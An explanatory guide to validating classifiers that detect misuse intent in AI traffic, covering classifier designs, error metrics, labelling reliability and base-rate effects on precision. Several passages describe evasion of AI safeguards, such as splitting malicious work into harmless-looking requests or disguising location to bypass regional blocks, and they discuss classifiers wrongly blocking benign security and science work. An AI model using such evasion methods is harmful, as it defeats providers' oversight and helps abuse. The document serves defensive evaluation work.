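# Validating Classifiers of User Intent Before Deploying Them on Live AI Traffic

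## What an intent classifier does and how its errors are counted

An intent classifier is a model trained to read a request to an AI system, or a whole conversation, and score how likely the user is to be seeking help with something the provider prohibits. AI companies run these classifiers alongside their chat and coding models to catch people who want help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons, because training a model to refuse is not enough. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a Google DeepMind paper, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) assume that current training methods do not make refusals robust. Validating a classifier means finding out how often it errs, and who is affected, before its scores have consequences for real users.

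The term "intent" is slightly misleading, because nobody can observe a user's purpose directly. The classifier works from a text, and the provider may also have the account's history. A request for a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) may come from a thief, or from an engineer who must prove the flaw is real before anyone will fix it. Requests that can serve both legitimate and harmful purposes are called dual-use, and they cause much of the difficulty in validation.

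The technique grew out of content moderation. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) described the classifier behind OpenAI's Moderation endpoint, which sorted text into categories such as sexual content, hate, violence and self-harm. Later classifiers targeted weapons and attacks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presented Anthropic's design for classifiers that target chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's developer page *Handle streaming refusals*, classifiers that can stop an answer midway have been in use since the Claude 4 models. In January 2026 Kramár and colleagues reported that Google had put cyber-misuse classifiers into Gemini, and in March OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) introduced the company's first general-purpose model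 with safeguards for "High" cyber capability. Anthropic has since released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that its help page, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, calls "intentionally broad".

### One request, from score to action

Suppose a user pastes part of a program into a chat and asks for code that exploits a flaw in it. The classifier gives the text a score, usually between 0 and 1, and the system compares that score with a threshold. If the score is lower, the system sends its answer and the user never notices the check. If the score is higher, the classifier has flagged the request, and policy determines what happens next.

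An intent classifier can examine much more text than the user typed. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the classifiers on Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 review everything the model reads, including memory, files and web search results. A page from a web search can therefore cause a classifier to flag an innocent question.

One possible action is fallback, in which a less capable model answers the flagged request. When the cyber classifiers on Opus 5 flag a request for penetration testing (an authorised attempt to break into a system), the older Opus 4.8 may answer instead. The user sees a notice, and the conversation stays on the older model until the user switches back. Other flags lead to a refusal. For example, Anthropic blocks attempts to extract a model's internal reasoning without passing them to another model.

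Developers who use the models through Anthropic's API have to turn on fallback themselves. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that without it, when a classifier blocks a request, they receive a normal response marked "refusal", with a category such as "cyber" or "bio" where one applies. The same page warns that benign security work and beneficial life-science work can trigger those categories. A refusal by the model itself carries the same mark, according to an Anthropic guide to billing, and the category tells a developer which classifier blocked the request. Anyone who counts refusals to judge a classifier has to separate its refusals from the model's own.

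The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes OpenAI's newest system, in which classifiers monitor the model's internal state as it writes. When they detect a pattern that suggests harmful content is coming, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check examines the content. It then either resumes or blocks the answer.

A flag can also count against the account. At OpenAI, accounts that reach defined risk thresholds may go to a deeper automated review and sometimes to a human reviewer. The company may then monitor the account more closely, put it under stricter blocking, ask the user to apply for a trusted-access programme, or suspend or ban the account. OpenAI calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool in an inherently dual-use domain". Whether a request is prohibited can also depend on the account, because OpenAI restricts help with chained exploits for users outside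 its trusted-access programme.

The action a classifier triggers matters to validation because it determines how much a mistake harms the user. A mistaken fallback gives the user a somewhat weaker answer, while a mistaken ban removes their access to the whole service. A classifier may therefore be good enough to trigger fallbacks but nowhere near good enough to trigger bans.

### Three designs and what they read

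Anthropic's first published system used fine-tuned language models, which are general models trained further for one job. Sharma and colleagues wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of restricted content (such as purifying restricted chemicals) and permitted content (such as explaining high-school chemistry). A language model then generated example requests and answers for every category to serve as training data. One classifier checked the user's input. A second checked the model's output and, after each token (a word or piece of a word), estimated the probability that the complete answer would be harmful. The system stopped the answer as soon as one estimate passed the threshold. Sharma and colleagues preferred fine-tuning to writing instructions for an off-the-shelf model because they could train away weaknesses as they found them, and because a specialised model needs less compute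 to run. Even so, the two classifiers added 23.7% to the compute needed for answering, and refusals on production traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points.

A prompted language model needs no training and is quick to build into a classifier. Kramár and colleagues added a fixed set of instructions to each user request, sent both to a Gemini model and treated its reply as the classification. The version they tested returned a decision without a score, so there was no threshold to adjust. They also tried eight other sets of instructions and saw no significant improvement. This method is also expensive, because checking every request with a model as capable as the one it protects could double the cost of the service.

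The cheapest design is the activation probe, a small classifier that reads the internal activations of the AI model it guards. As a language model processes text it computes a long list of numbers for every token, and those lists carry information about what the text means. The simplest probe averages them and applies one learned formula:

score = σ(w · x̄ + b)

Here x̄ is the average activation over the text, w is a list of learned weights, b is a learned constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Since the guarded model has already computed the activations, the probe adds very little computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's successor to the 2025 system, gives an example with open models in which a probe takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate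 classifier. The drawback is that each probe is specific to one model. OpenAI trains and tunes its activation classifiers separately for each model because activation patterns differ between models, so a probe's test results do not carry over to the next release.

Any of these designs can read the input, the output or both together. Kramár and colleagues studied inputs only. Cunningham and colleagues replaced Anthropic's separate input and output classifiers with an exchange classifier, because some answers look harmless without the question. It scores the prompt first, then rescores the conversation as the model writes its answer. The first version of the exchange classifier used about 50% more compute than the older pair.

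This choice also determines what counts as an error. If a user plainly asks for attack code and the model declines, an input classifier should flag the conversation but an output classifier should not. The two classifiers' error rates therefore measure different things, even on the same conversations.

Large providers now tend to combine designs in a cascade, in which a classifier that needs little computing screens all traffic and passes suspicious items to a more accurate one. The first stage can raise many false alarms, because its flags lead to a second check and not to a refusal. In the final system of Cunningham and colleagues, a probe screened every exchange on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and escalated about 5.5% of traffic to a fine-tuned model. The system then combined the two scores, and it would have refused 0.05% of queries, or roughly one in every 110 that the probe escalated. It used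 about a fortieth of the computing that the single exchange classifier had needed. Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds on the probe's score. Their system passes requests with very low scores, flags those with very high ones, and sends only those in between to a language model. OpenAI's first stage only detects whether the conversation touches biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. A second model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoner, then classifies the answer against a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. In all these designs, a prohibited request that the first stage passes never reaches the second, so the cascade cannot catch any prohibited request that its first stage misses.

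### Counting the errors

A classifier's decision is a true positive if it flags a prohibited request, a false positive if it flags a benign one, a false negative if it passes a prohibited one, and a true negative if it passes a benign one. The counts below are invented and cover 10,000 requests whose true status is known.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 160 (true positives) | 40 (false negatives) | 200 |
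| Benign | 98 (false positives) | 9,702 (true negatives) | 9,800 |
| Total | 258 | 9,742 | 10,000 |

Six measures follow from the table.

- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign items that the classifier flags: 98 of 9,800, or 1%.
- The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of prohibited items that it misses: 40 of 200, or 20%.
- Recall is one minus the false negative rate, here 80%.
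- Prevalence is the share of traffic that is in fact prohibited: 200 of 10,000, or 2%.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that are in fact prohibited: 160 of 258, or 62%.
- The flag rate is the share of all traffic that the classifier marks, rightly or wrongly: 258 of 10,000, or about 2.6%.

People often confuse the false positive rate with the share of flags that are wrong. In the table, the first is 1% and the second is 38%. Both are calculated from the same 98 mistakes, but the first is a percentage of all permitted requests and the second is a percentage of all flags. The gap widens as prohibited requests become rarer.

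The flag rate is the only one of the six that a provider can measure on live traffic without knowing users' intent, which makes it popular and easy to over-interpret. The 0.05% reported by Cunningham and colleagues is a flag rate. It means that at most five queries in 10,000 could have been refused by mistake, but it doesn't show how many prohibited requests got through.

Plain accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is nearly useless here. The classifier in the table has an accuracy of 98.6%, but a program that flagged nothing would have an accuracy of 98%. Markov and colleagues found the same problem when they audited their human annotators. Agreement between annotators and auditors could look arbitrarily good because almost everything in the sample was harmless.

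Raising the threshold flags fewer benign requests but misses more prohibited ones. A false positive rate quoted alone is not evidence of quality, because a classifier that flags nothing has a false positive rate of zero. Comparing classifiers fairly requires holding one error rate fixed. Cunningham and colleagues did this by setting their classifiers to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and comparing how many attacks each one missed.

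An evaluation should also state whether it counts errors per request or per user, because a low error rate per request can mean a high one per user. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of benign requests, and its mistakes are independent, a benign user who sends 50 requests has about a 40% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once.

### Why a good laboratory score does not settle the matter

All these rates assume that the labels are correct, but labels can be wrong or can measure something other than what the provider cares about. Kramár and colleagues suspect that labelling errors account for some of the poor results in their own tests. Markov and colleagues call the boundaries between their categories "inherently subjective". Their scheme counts a sentence such as "I will kill you" as violence, though it may be unobjectionable in fiction. For dual-use requests, even careful labelling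 may not solve the problem. When it introduced GPT-5, OpenAI wrote that a binary line between answering and refusing suits biology and cybersecurity badly, since a request may be safe to answer in general terms. A classifier that matches a yes-or-no label perfectly may have learned to recognise a topic rather than the user's intent.

Misuse is also rare. In the user prompts that Markov and colleagues sampled, 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% involved hateful threats. A random sample of 10,000 prompts would contain about four examples of self-harm and one or two of hateful threats, too few to measure how many a classifier misses. Laboratory test sets get around this by including many more prohibited examples, but the precision measured on them then applies to a mix of prompts that does not occur in live traffic.

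An average error rate can hide the fact that a classifier wrongly flags some users far more often than others. In tests by Kramár and colleagues, a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 0.3% of ordinary prompts but 14.09% of hard negatives, which are benign items that closely resemble prohibited ones. These were short security questions, such as how attackers exploited a known flaw in the 2017 breach at the credit bureau Equifax. Flash also wrongly flagged 19.67% of longer benign conversations about security. The larger Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly flagged 6.71% of the short questions, but it missed 16.01% of short attack requests, compared with 8.58% for Flash. Either classifier would rarely flag someone who writes recipes or ordinary code, but Flash would wrongly flag about one in seven of a security analyst's short questions of this kind. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that the extra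 checks can slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity.

Finally, live traffic differs from test data. Models that Markov and colleagues trained on public datasets did poorly on OpenAI's own traffic. They thought this was because the public texts were mostly short and often came from Wikipedia or Twitter, while real prompts were much longer and often contained worked examples for the model to imitate. Four years later, Kramár and colleagues named the same kind of mismatch as the main unsolved problem with probes, which lose accuracy on very long prompts if they were trained on short ones.

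## Defining the target and checking the labels

To calculate a false positive rate, someone must first label which items in the test set are benign. Each label is a judgement about the text, because the labeller has no more access to the user's purpose than the classifier does. A classifier trained on these labels learns whatever separates the benign texts from the prohibited ones, which may be topic, wording or policy category.

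*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of public chatbot conversations, used a language model to sort conversations by whether the chatbot had completed the user's task. The study's two authors then labelled 300 of the conversations themselves and found that, apart from simple errors, the model was mostly detecting how concrete the task was. If a user only typed "Hi", for example, there was nothing to complete. An intent classifier can fail in the same way. If most of the prohibited examples in its training data are about viruses and most of the benign ones are not, it can score well by recognising virology.

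### Topic, content, request and person

Labellers can aim at four different targets, and test sets often mix them.

| Target | Question for the labeller | What the labeller needs |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful topic | Is the text about a dangerous subject? | The text |
| Harmful content | Would the text help someone cause serious harm? | The text, usually the model's answer |
| Prohibited request | Does the policy forbid giving this user this help? | The request, its context, the written policy and sometimes the account's permissions |
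| Malicious person | Does the user mean to cause harm? | Evidence from outside the conversation |

A student who asks about the history of anthrax attacks raises a dangerous topic but fits none of the table's other categories. If a user demands attack code and the model refuses, the conversation contains a prohibited request but no harmful content.

Labels for people can differ from labels for requests. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, Anthropic's September 2026 report on operations it disrupted, describes a group of Russia-based freelancers who used Claude to build software for a swarm of attack drones. Anthropic linked nine accounts to the group, and eight of them had done only ordinary freelance work. Every message from all nine accounts might count as harmful if the target is malicious people, but if the target is prohibited requests, a classifier that flags traffic from those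 eight is producing false positives.

Whoever designs the test also has to decide, before labelling starts, whether to label messages, conversations or accounts. The same report describes an Iranian actor who split the work on phishing pages and malware into web-development requests that were each harmless on their own. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards performed less consistently on the fragments. A labeller who reads one message at a time will correctly mark each fragment benign, and a classifier that passes all of them will score perfectly on that test set.

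Most validation work should use prohibited requests as the target, because a labeller can identify them from the policy and the text. The policy still has to distinguish prohibited requests from permitted ones, which is hard in biology.

### The chikungunya grant proposal

In May 2026 Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help writing a grant application. The applicants proposed gain-of-function research, which genetically alters an organism to give it a new or stronger property, on the chikungunya virus. This mosquito-borne virus can cause weeks or months of severe pain and fever, and there is no licensed treatment. The project concerned how well the virus spreads and how it evades the immune system. Such research could help develop vaccines and could also make the virus more dangerous. Details in the application suggested that the researchers were civilians, but they planned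 to do the work at a military institute.

Anthropic investigated further and found that the request had come through a platform that served dozens of life scientists, disguised their location to get around Anthropic's regional blocks, and sent a competitor's model the questions that Claude would refuse. This is good evidence that the operators were evading access rules, but much weaker evidence about the purpose of the research, since a vaccine researcher in a blocked region would also need a way around the block. Anthropic banned the accounts but wrote of the scientists in its biology cases, "We do not assert that they intended harm." According to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, uncertainty about the researchers' aims was one reason the company withheld their names. Without the names, outsiders can't check Anthropic's interpretation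 of the case.

Whether the block was correct depends on the classifier's target. If the policy forbids helping anyone make a virus more transmissible, the request is prohibited and the block is a true positive. If the target is malicious people, any label for the item would be a guess.

The classifiers did not block a second grant application in the same report, because it focused explicitly on weakening a virus. A customer of a reseller had used Claude Opus 5 to draft the complete proposal, in about an hour, for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The research would find genes that disable an immune defence and confirm that the virus weakens without them. Anthropic points out that the same knowledge is equally useful to someone who wants to preserve or strengthen the genes' function. The two applications got opposite decisions because of what their texts proposed,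 and the classifiers had no access to the user's aim in either case. Wording can also change, as it did in later documents from the chikungunya project, which described the changes to the virus in terms that emphasised loss of function.

In two further cases, researchers used Claude to study and redesign toxins, and the biology classifier let most of the work through. These were not misses given the classifier's target, because Anthropic built it to keep novices away from known weapons with catastrophic potential. They might be recorded as possible misses if the target were malicious people.

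The company concludes that nobody can reliably identify a user's intent in highly technical dual-use fields, and that a classifier alone cannot both allow the benefits and prevent the harm. It favours trusted-user programmes for the most capable biology features. It also argues that asking the user would not always help, because most of the thousands of scientists in Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, believed they were doing basic or defensive research.

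### Writing the rules and labelling the items

If labellers can't determine a user's purpose, they need a rule about the text that two people can apply in the same way, with examples from both sides of the line. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) reproduces a simple instruction for deciding whether a message is likely to be part of someone's job. "Rewrite this HR complaint" counts as work and "does ice reduce pimples?" doesn't. Those examples are easy to tell apart, which is fine for counting office use. Misuse rules need pairs of similar requests that fall on opposite sides of the line, such as a request to explain how a published exploit works and a request to adapt it to a named company's server without permission.

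How strictly people read a rule can affect the results more than anything else in the procedure. In *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, Yan (2026) measured what share of the plain-language security instructions that programmers write for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, matched a built-in control that could enforce them. One annotator's loose reading gave 14.3%, and the strict reading that Yan adopted gave 4.4%. Yan attributes the difference mainly to the matching standard rather than sampling error. Yan published the labeling steps and the mistakes, which makes the study a useful model for labeling even though its subject is not user intent.

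Yan fixed the definitions and a reference table of controls before labelling began. Two security practitioners labelled the same 180 instructions without seeing each other's answers or those of a language model that had already classified them. They disagreed on 22 of them, and Yan settled every disagreement using the fixed table. A later check of the table found three errors. None changed a label, and Yan reported them without editing the table.

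When the annotators disagreed about whether an instruction concerned security at all, Yan's second annotator was almost always the one who said it did. Careless mistakes would go both ways, so this pattern suggests that the two annotators understood the boundary differently. The solution is to clarify the rule and label the data again, because outvoting one annotator would leave the rule ambiguous. A provider that later changes its rules, as Anthropic did with its biology rules for Fable 5, must also revisit the labels made under the old ones.

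Some items will remain undecidable, so the procedure needs a category for them. *Large Language Models in the Task of Automatic Validation of Text Classifier Predictions* (2025) includes instructions for a model labelling customer-support messages that allow for texts with no intent or none of the listed ones. Without such an option, labellers have to guess, and their guesses enter the test set as correct labels. Deleting the hard items is no better, because the classifier will have to decide similar ones once deployed.

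A tester can report the false positive rate (FPR) as a range to show how much it depends on undecidable items. Suppose a classifier flags 50 of 10,000 clearly benign items and 60 of 100 undecidable ones. Its FPR is 0.5% if the tester leaves out the undecidable items and about 1.1% if the tester counts them all as benign.

Labellers should also see roughly what the classifier sees. If they know an account's history and the classifier does not, some of its apparent errors come from missing information. The choice of items can also bias the result. In *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), an author checked a classifier of health questions on 100 messages, each chosen because its label matched the label of the whole conversation. This excluded messages where the topic had shifted, which are probably harder to classify.

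### Experts, crowds, synthetic text and models

Domain experts are the natural choice to label dual-use items, and Google DeepMind used them for the hard negatives in its cyber tests. But experts don't always agree, and non-experts can agree well when the categories are familiar. In *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (2026), two trained research assistants classified the purpose of 1,600 sessions on a chatbot platform and reached a kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, the two researchers who designed the study reached only 0.25 on task completion. Most of their disagreements were about conversations with no concrete task, which they evidently viewed differently.

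Crowd workers cost less and can label many items quickly. They can recognise a threat or an openly stated plan, but they can't be expected to know whether a change to a viral protein is routine. A provider may also be unwilling to show them hazardous material or private conversations. Their labels for weapons and cyberattacks are most useful on the easy, benign items that make up most of a test set.

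To make synthetic data, developers instruct a language model to write a prohibited or a benign request, then label the text according to the instruction. Sharma and colleagues produced the training data for Anthropic's first weapons classifiers this way. The method avoids disagreement between annotators, but the model may write a request that doesn't match its label or is too obvious. Anthropic observes that open statements of malice often come from unsophisticated users, while capable ones make their requests look beneficial. A synthetic test set full of openly malicious requests will therefore overstate how well a classifier finds the capable malicious users who matter most.

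A language model can also label existing texts at almost no cost, but its errors tend to be systematic. In Yan's study, the model found every instruction that had a matching control according to the adjudicated labels, but only 35% of the matches it reported were correct. Some of the false matches arose because the prompt told the model to count uncertain cases as matches. The model also repeatedly reported a match when an instruction mentioned a command that a control could block, and missed conditions such as "only when cutting a release". A model that labels misuse could make the same kind of error by flagging an exploit and missing the written authorisation to test it. The bias ran the other way when the model labelled whether instructions concerned security, and it missed about a third of those that did.

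If the labels and the classifier come from the same model family, they may share the same errors, and the test will not detect them. For example, if both treat all discussion of malware as prohibited, the classifier will score very well on the test but repeatedly flag security analysts once it is deployed.

Model labels are still useful for finding items worth reviewing by hand. Yan used a model to sort instructions into three groups of 3,791, 726 and 144, drew 60 from each, and weighted the results by group size. Each instruction drawn from the largest group represents about 63, so a single one that the model wrongly dismissed noticeably changes the estimated recall. Yan estimated recall at 67%, with a 95% confidence interval from 52% to 87%.

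### Cohen's kappa when harmful items are rare

Percentages of agreement flatter labellers when nearly everything is benign. Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance if each kept to their own overall rate of "harmful" and "benign" labels but assigned them at random. The formula is

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed share of items on which they agree and pₑ is the share expected by chance. Suppose two raters label 1,000 requests as follows.

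| | B: harmful | B: benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: harmful | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| A: benign | 8 | 980 | 988 |
| Total | 13 | 987 | 1,000 |

The two raters agree on 985 of the 1,000 items, so pₒ is 0.985. Rater A labels 1.2% of items harmful and rater B labels 1.3%. By chance, they would both say "harmful" on 0.012 × 0.013 of the items and both say "benign" on 0.988 × 0.987, so pₑ is about 0.9753. Kappa is (0.985 − 0.9753) / (1 − 0.9753), or about 0.39.

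The low figure reflects a real problem. Of the 20 items that at least one rater called harmful, both raters called only five harmful. A classifier that copied rater B exactly would find 5 of the 12 items rater A called harmful, a recall of 42%, but would have a recall of 100% against B's own labels. Any recall figure from this test set depends more on which rater supplied the labels than on the classifier.

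The raters disagreed on only 1.5% of items, however, so kappa doesn't show that they were careless. If the same 15 disagreements had occurred in a set with equal numbers of harmful and benign items, kappa would have been about 0.97. A kappa from a test set enriched with attacks therefore cannot be compared with one from ordinary traffic. The correction for chance is small when there are many categories of similar size. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* used twelve health intents, and chance agreement was only 0.17 even though the mix was skewed.

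Kappa is also unstable when few items are harmful. If the two raters had agreed that three of the disputed items were harmful, kappa would have risen from 0.39 to about 0.57. Having both raters label many more items that at least one of them is likely to call harmful would make it more stable.

Some researchers add statistics that are less sensitive to rarity. Yan reported Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently, and positive agreement, which is twice the number of items both raters call positive divided by the sum of the number each rater calls positive. In the invented table, AC1 is about 0.98, but positive agreement is only 10/25, or 0.40, because the raters often disagree about which items are positive. For rare misuse, the full table of counts and the positive agreement are the most informative results to publish.

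A high value on any of these measures shows only that people can apply the rule consistently. Two raters who both treat virology as a sign of malice will agree perfectly, even when they are wrong. Yan notes that the study's own kappas of 0.77 and 0.89 show that others could reproduce the labels with the same guide, but do not prove that the guide puts the boundary in the right place.

### A general intent classifier against human raters

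One of the best-documented checks of an intent classifier comes from *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), which used language models to sort messages by purpose rather than to detect misuse. "Asking" meant seeking information or advice, "Doing" meant requesting a piece of work, and "Expressing" covered messages that did neither. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* explains that the researchers did not read users' messages. They tested the classifiers on the public WildChat conversations instead.

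They used 46 messages to choose prompts and models, and measured agreement on 149 others, which three in-house annotators had labelled. The most common human label counted as correct, and a senior annotator broke ties.

| Classification | Human against human (κ) | Model against most common human label (κ) |
|---|---|---|
| Related to work | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Asking, Doing or Expressing | 0.60 | 0.74 |
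| Conversation topic | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| User's satisfaction | 0.20 | 0.14 |

The comparison favours the model in the first three rows, where it appears to beat the humans. A majority label removes individual slips, so it is easier to agree with than a single colleague is. When Chatterji and colleagues treated the model as one more annotator, agreement on Asking, Doing and Expressing rose only from 0.60 to 0.63. Another weakness is that the classifier read up to ten earlier messages, while the annotators got a one-sentence summary of the user's intent written by a language model. That summary may have nudged them towards the model's interpretation.

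Of the four, satisfaction is the closest to the kind of intent that matters for misuse, because users rarely state it. Both humans and the model were bad at judging it. Chatterji and colleagues could check the classifier against outside evidence from about 60,000 cases in which a user clicked thumbs up or thumbs down and then sent another message. After a thumbs down, the classifier was about as likely to rate the interaction good as bad. Providers have no comparable feedback on harmful intent. Their nearest substitute is an account investigation, which did not settle the user's purpose in the chikungunya case.

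Public conversations are an imperfect stand-in for private ones. WildChat's users chose a free research service, and *How people use ChatGPT* estimates that the collection overstates programming by a factor of four to seven compared with a broader sample. In a different paper of the same title, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) rebuilt the Asking, Doing and Expressing classifier and ran it on conversations donated by users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Kappa against one author's labels for 194 conversations was 0.55, ranging from 0.44 in Nigeria to 0.72 in Brazil. The differences between countries are rough because each had only about 50 conversations, and the single labeller read some of them in translation. The researchers had also dropped ambiguous conversations, which probably raised the score.

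Overall accuracy was 81%, but the Expressing label was much less reliable. The classifier found 78% of the conversations that the human called Expressing, yet only 35% of its own Expressing labels were right. People often mentioned a worry while asking for help, and the classifier labeled the conversation based on the worry instead of the request. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella therefore treat its count of Expressing conversations as an upper limit. None of these users had any reason to disguise what they wanted, so classifying misuse is a harder version of the same task.

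### How wrong labels limit the measured error

Even a small share of wrong labels can swamp the error rates that providers hope to measure. Suppose that 1% of a "benign" test set actually consists of prohibited requests. A perfect classifier flags all of them and nothing else, and the test gives it an FPR of 1%. More generally, if e is the share of mislabelled items and the classifier catches them as often as other prohibited items,

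measured FPR = (1 − e) × true FPR + e × recall

A test set of 20,000 requests labeled benign might contain 200 that are actually prohibited. A classifier with a true false positive rate (FPR) of 0.05% and a recall of 90% would wrongly flag about 10 of the benign requests and correctly flag 180 of the prohibited ones. Because all 190 are labeled benign, its measured FPR would be 0.95%, nineteen times the true rate. A classifier with the same true FPR but a recall of only 50% would have a measured FPR of 0.55%, so choosing the one with the lower measured FPR would mean choosing the one that misses more prohibited requests.

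An FPR of 0.05% therefore cannot be verified on this set as it stands. Relabelling all 20,000 requests would be expensive, but only flagged requests count toward the numerator of the FPR, so experts can reread just the 190 flags and find the 10 real mistakes. This corrects the FPR almost completely, but the 20 prohibited requests that the classifier passed are still wrongly counted as successes.

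Labelling errors in the prohibited set have a similar effect on the FNR. If 5% of the items labelled prohibited are harmless, a perfect classifier passes them and appears to miss 5% of attacks. To correct that figure, experts have to reread the items in this set that the classifier passed.

Rereading only the disputed items introduces its own bias. *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring* (2026) describes a check of a classifier that detected tool calls in language model outputs. The human annotator and the classifier disagreed on 13 of 98 outputs. After rereading those 13, the annotator changed 10 labels, all to match the classifier, and kappa rose from 0.71 to 0.94. Most of these reversals corrected real mistakes, where the annotator had overlooked tool calls in the middle of long outputs. But because the review covered only disagreements, it could not uncover errors that the annotator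 and the classifier shared. People who relabel flagged items can reduce this bias by mixing in items that the classifier passed and hiding its decisions from the experts until they have finished.

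## Working out what an error rate means when misuse is rare

With trustworthy labels, a tester can measure a classifier's recall and its false positive rate (FPR). But the share of its flags that will be correct on live traffic also depends on prevalence, the fraction of that traffic that is misuse.

### From error rates to precision

A hypothetical service handles 10 million conversations a day, of which 1 in 100,000 is prohibited. Its classifier has a recall of 90% and an FPR of 0.05%. Each day it flags 90 of the 100 prohibited conversations and about 5,000 of the 9,999,900 benign ones. Precision is therefore 90 out of 5,090, or 1.8%. More than 98% of the flags are mistakes, although the classifier is wrong about only one benign conversation in 2,000.

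Bayes' rule gives the general formula. If π is prevalence, r is recall and f is the FPR,

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

The numerator is the share of all traffic that the classifier flags correctly, and the denominator is the flag rate. When misuse is rare, 1 − π is almost 1, so precision depends on how πr compares with the false positive rate, f. In the example, πr is 0.0009% and f is about 56 times as large. Perfect recall would raise precision only to 2.0%. For half the flags to be right, f would have to fall to about 0.0009%, or one wrongly flagged conversation per 111,000 benign ones.

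A flag is still informative, since a flagged conversation is nearly 1,800 times as likely to be prohibited as one picked at random. It just starts from a very low probability. The same classifier would look much better on a service with more misuse:

| Prevalence | Prohibited per day | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 9,000 | 4,995 | 64% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 900 | 5,000 | 15% |
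| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 90 | 5,000 | 1.8% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 | 9 | 5,000 | 0.18% |

Computer security researchers faced this problem long before chatbots. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small network that logs 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, the network's only security officer would face about 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones. Several detectors tested by other researchers had false alarm rates 10 to 1,000 times higher than the scenario required. Axelsson concluded that the limiting factor for such a system is its ability to suppress false alarms, and that its false alarm rate should be judged against the number of intrusions one expects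 to find.

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), a popular summary statistic, is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless item. It does not change with prevalence, so it does not show how many alerts will be false when attacks are rare. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports a detector with a respectable AUROC of 0.879. With its threshold set to catch 80% of attacks, and attacks making up 2% of cases, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. At a prevalence of 0.1%, its precision would be 0.4%. Precision also depended on the mix of harmless items. At 2% prevalence, it was 11.7% against ordinary benign cases only and 3.9% against hard negatives only.

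AUROC can also mislead about recall. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) studied detectors of jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. Some detectors with a high AUROC caught few jailbreaks of a particular kind once the threshold was strict enough to keep false positives low. The paper recommends reporting, for each kind of attack, the share that a detector catches at a stated low FPR.

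Providers rarely know prevalence well enough to put a single value into the formula. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) therefore recommends reporting precision over a plausible range. In its worked example, a defence that stops 90% of attacks and wrongly interrupts 1% of benign interactions has a precision of 47.6% when 1% of interactions are attacks and 8.3% when 0.1% are. At the lower prevalence, cutting wrongful interruptions to 0.1% raises precision back to 47.4%, so the FPR must fall tenfold to keep precision roughly constant when prevalence falls tenfold.

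Rarity also makes prevalence hard to measure. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that around 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and warns that small differences in method can change such figures significantly. The company compares the task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. OpenAI did not publish the precision or recall of its measurement, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the 0.01% is false positives.

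A correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 subtracts the expected false positives from the flag rate:

prevalence = (flag rate − f) / (r − f)

In the running example the flag rate is 0.0509%, and the formula correctly returns a prevalence of 1 in 100,000. But if the tester believes the FPR is 0.049% instead of the true 0.05%, the estimated prevalence more than doubles, and at 0.051% the estimate is negative. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which used a model to search police crash reports for harm to pregnant women and fetuses, warns that the corrected count becomes meaningless at a prevalence near one in a thousand, a hundred times that of the running example, unless the classifier makes almost no false positives.

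### What a second stage or a reviewer changes

Suppose the service sends its 5,090 flagged conversations to a second classifier before acting. Prevalence in this pool is 1.8%, much higher than in the full traffic, so the same error rates give much higher precision. If the second classifier catches 90% of the prohibited conversations it receives and wrongly flags 1% of the benign ones, 81 true flags and 50 false ones remain. Precision rises to 62%, but recall falls to 81% because each stage misses some prohibited conversations.

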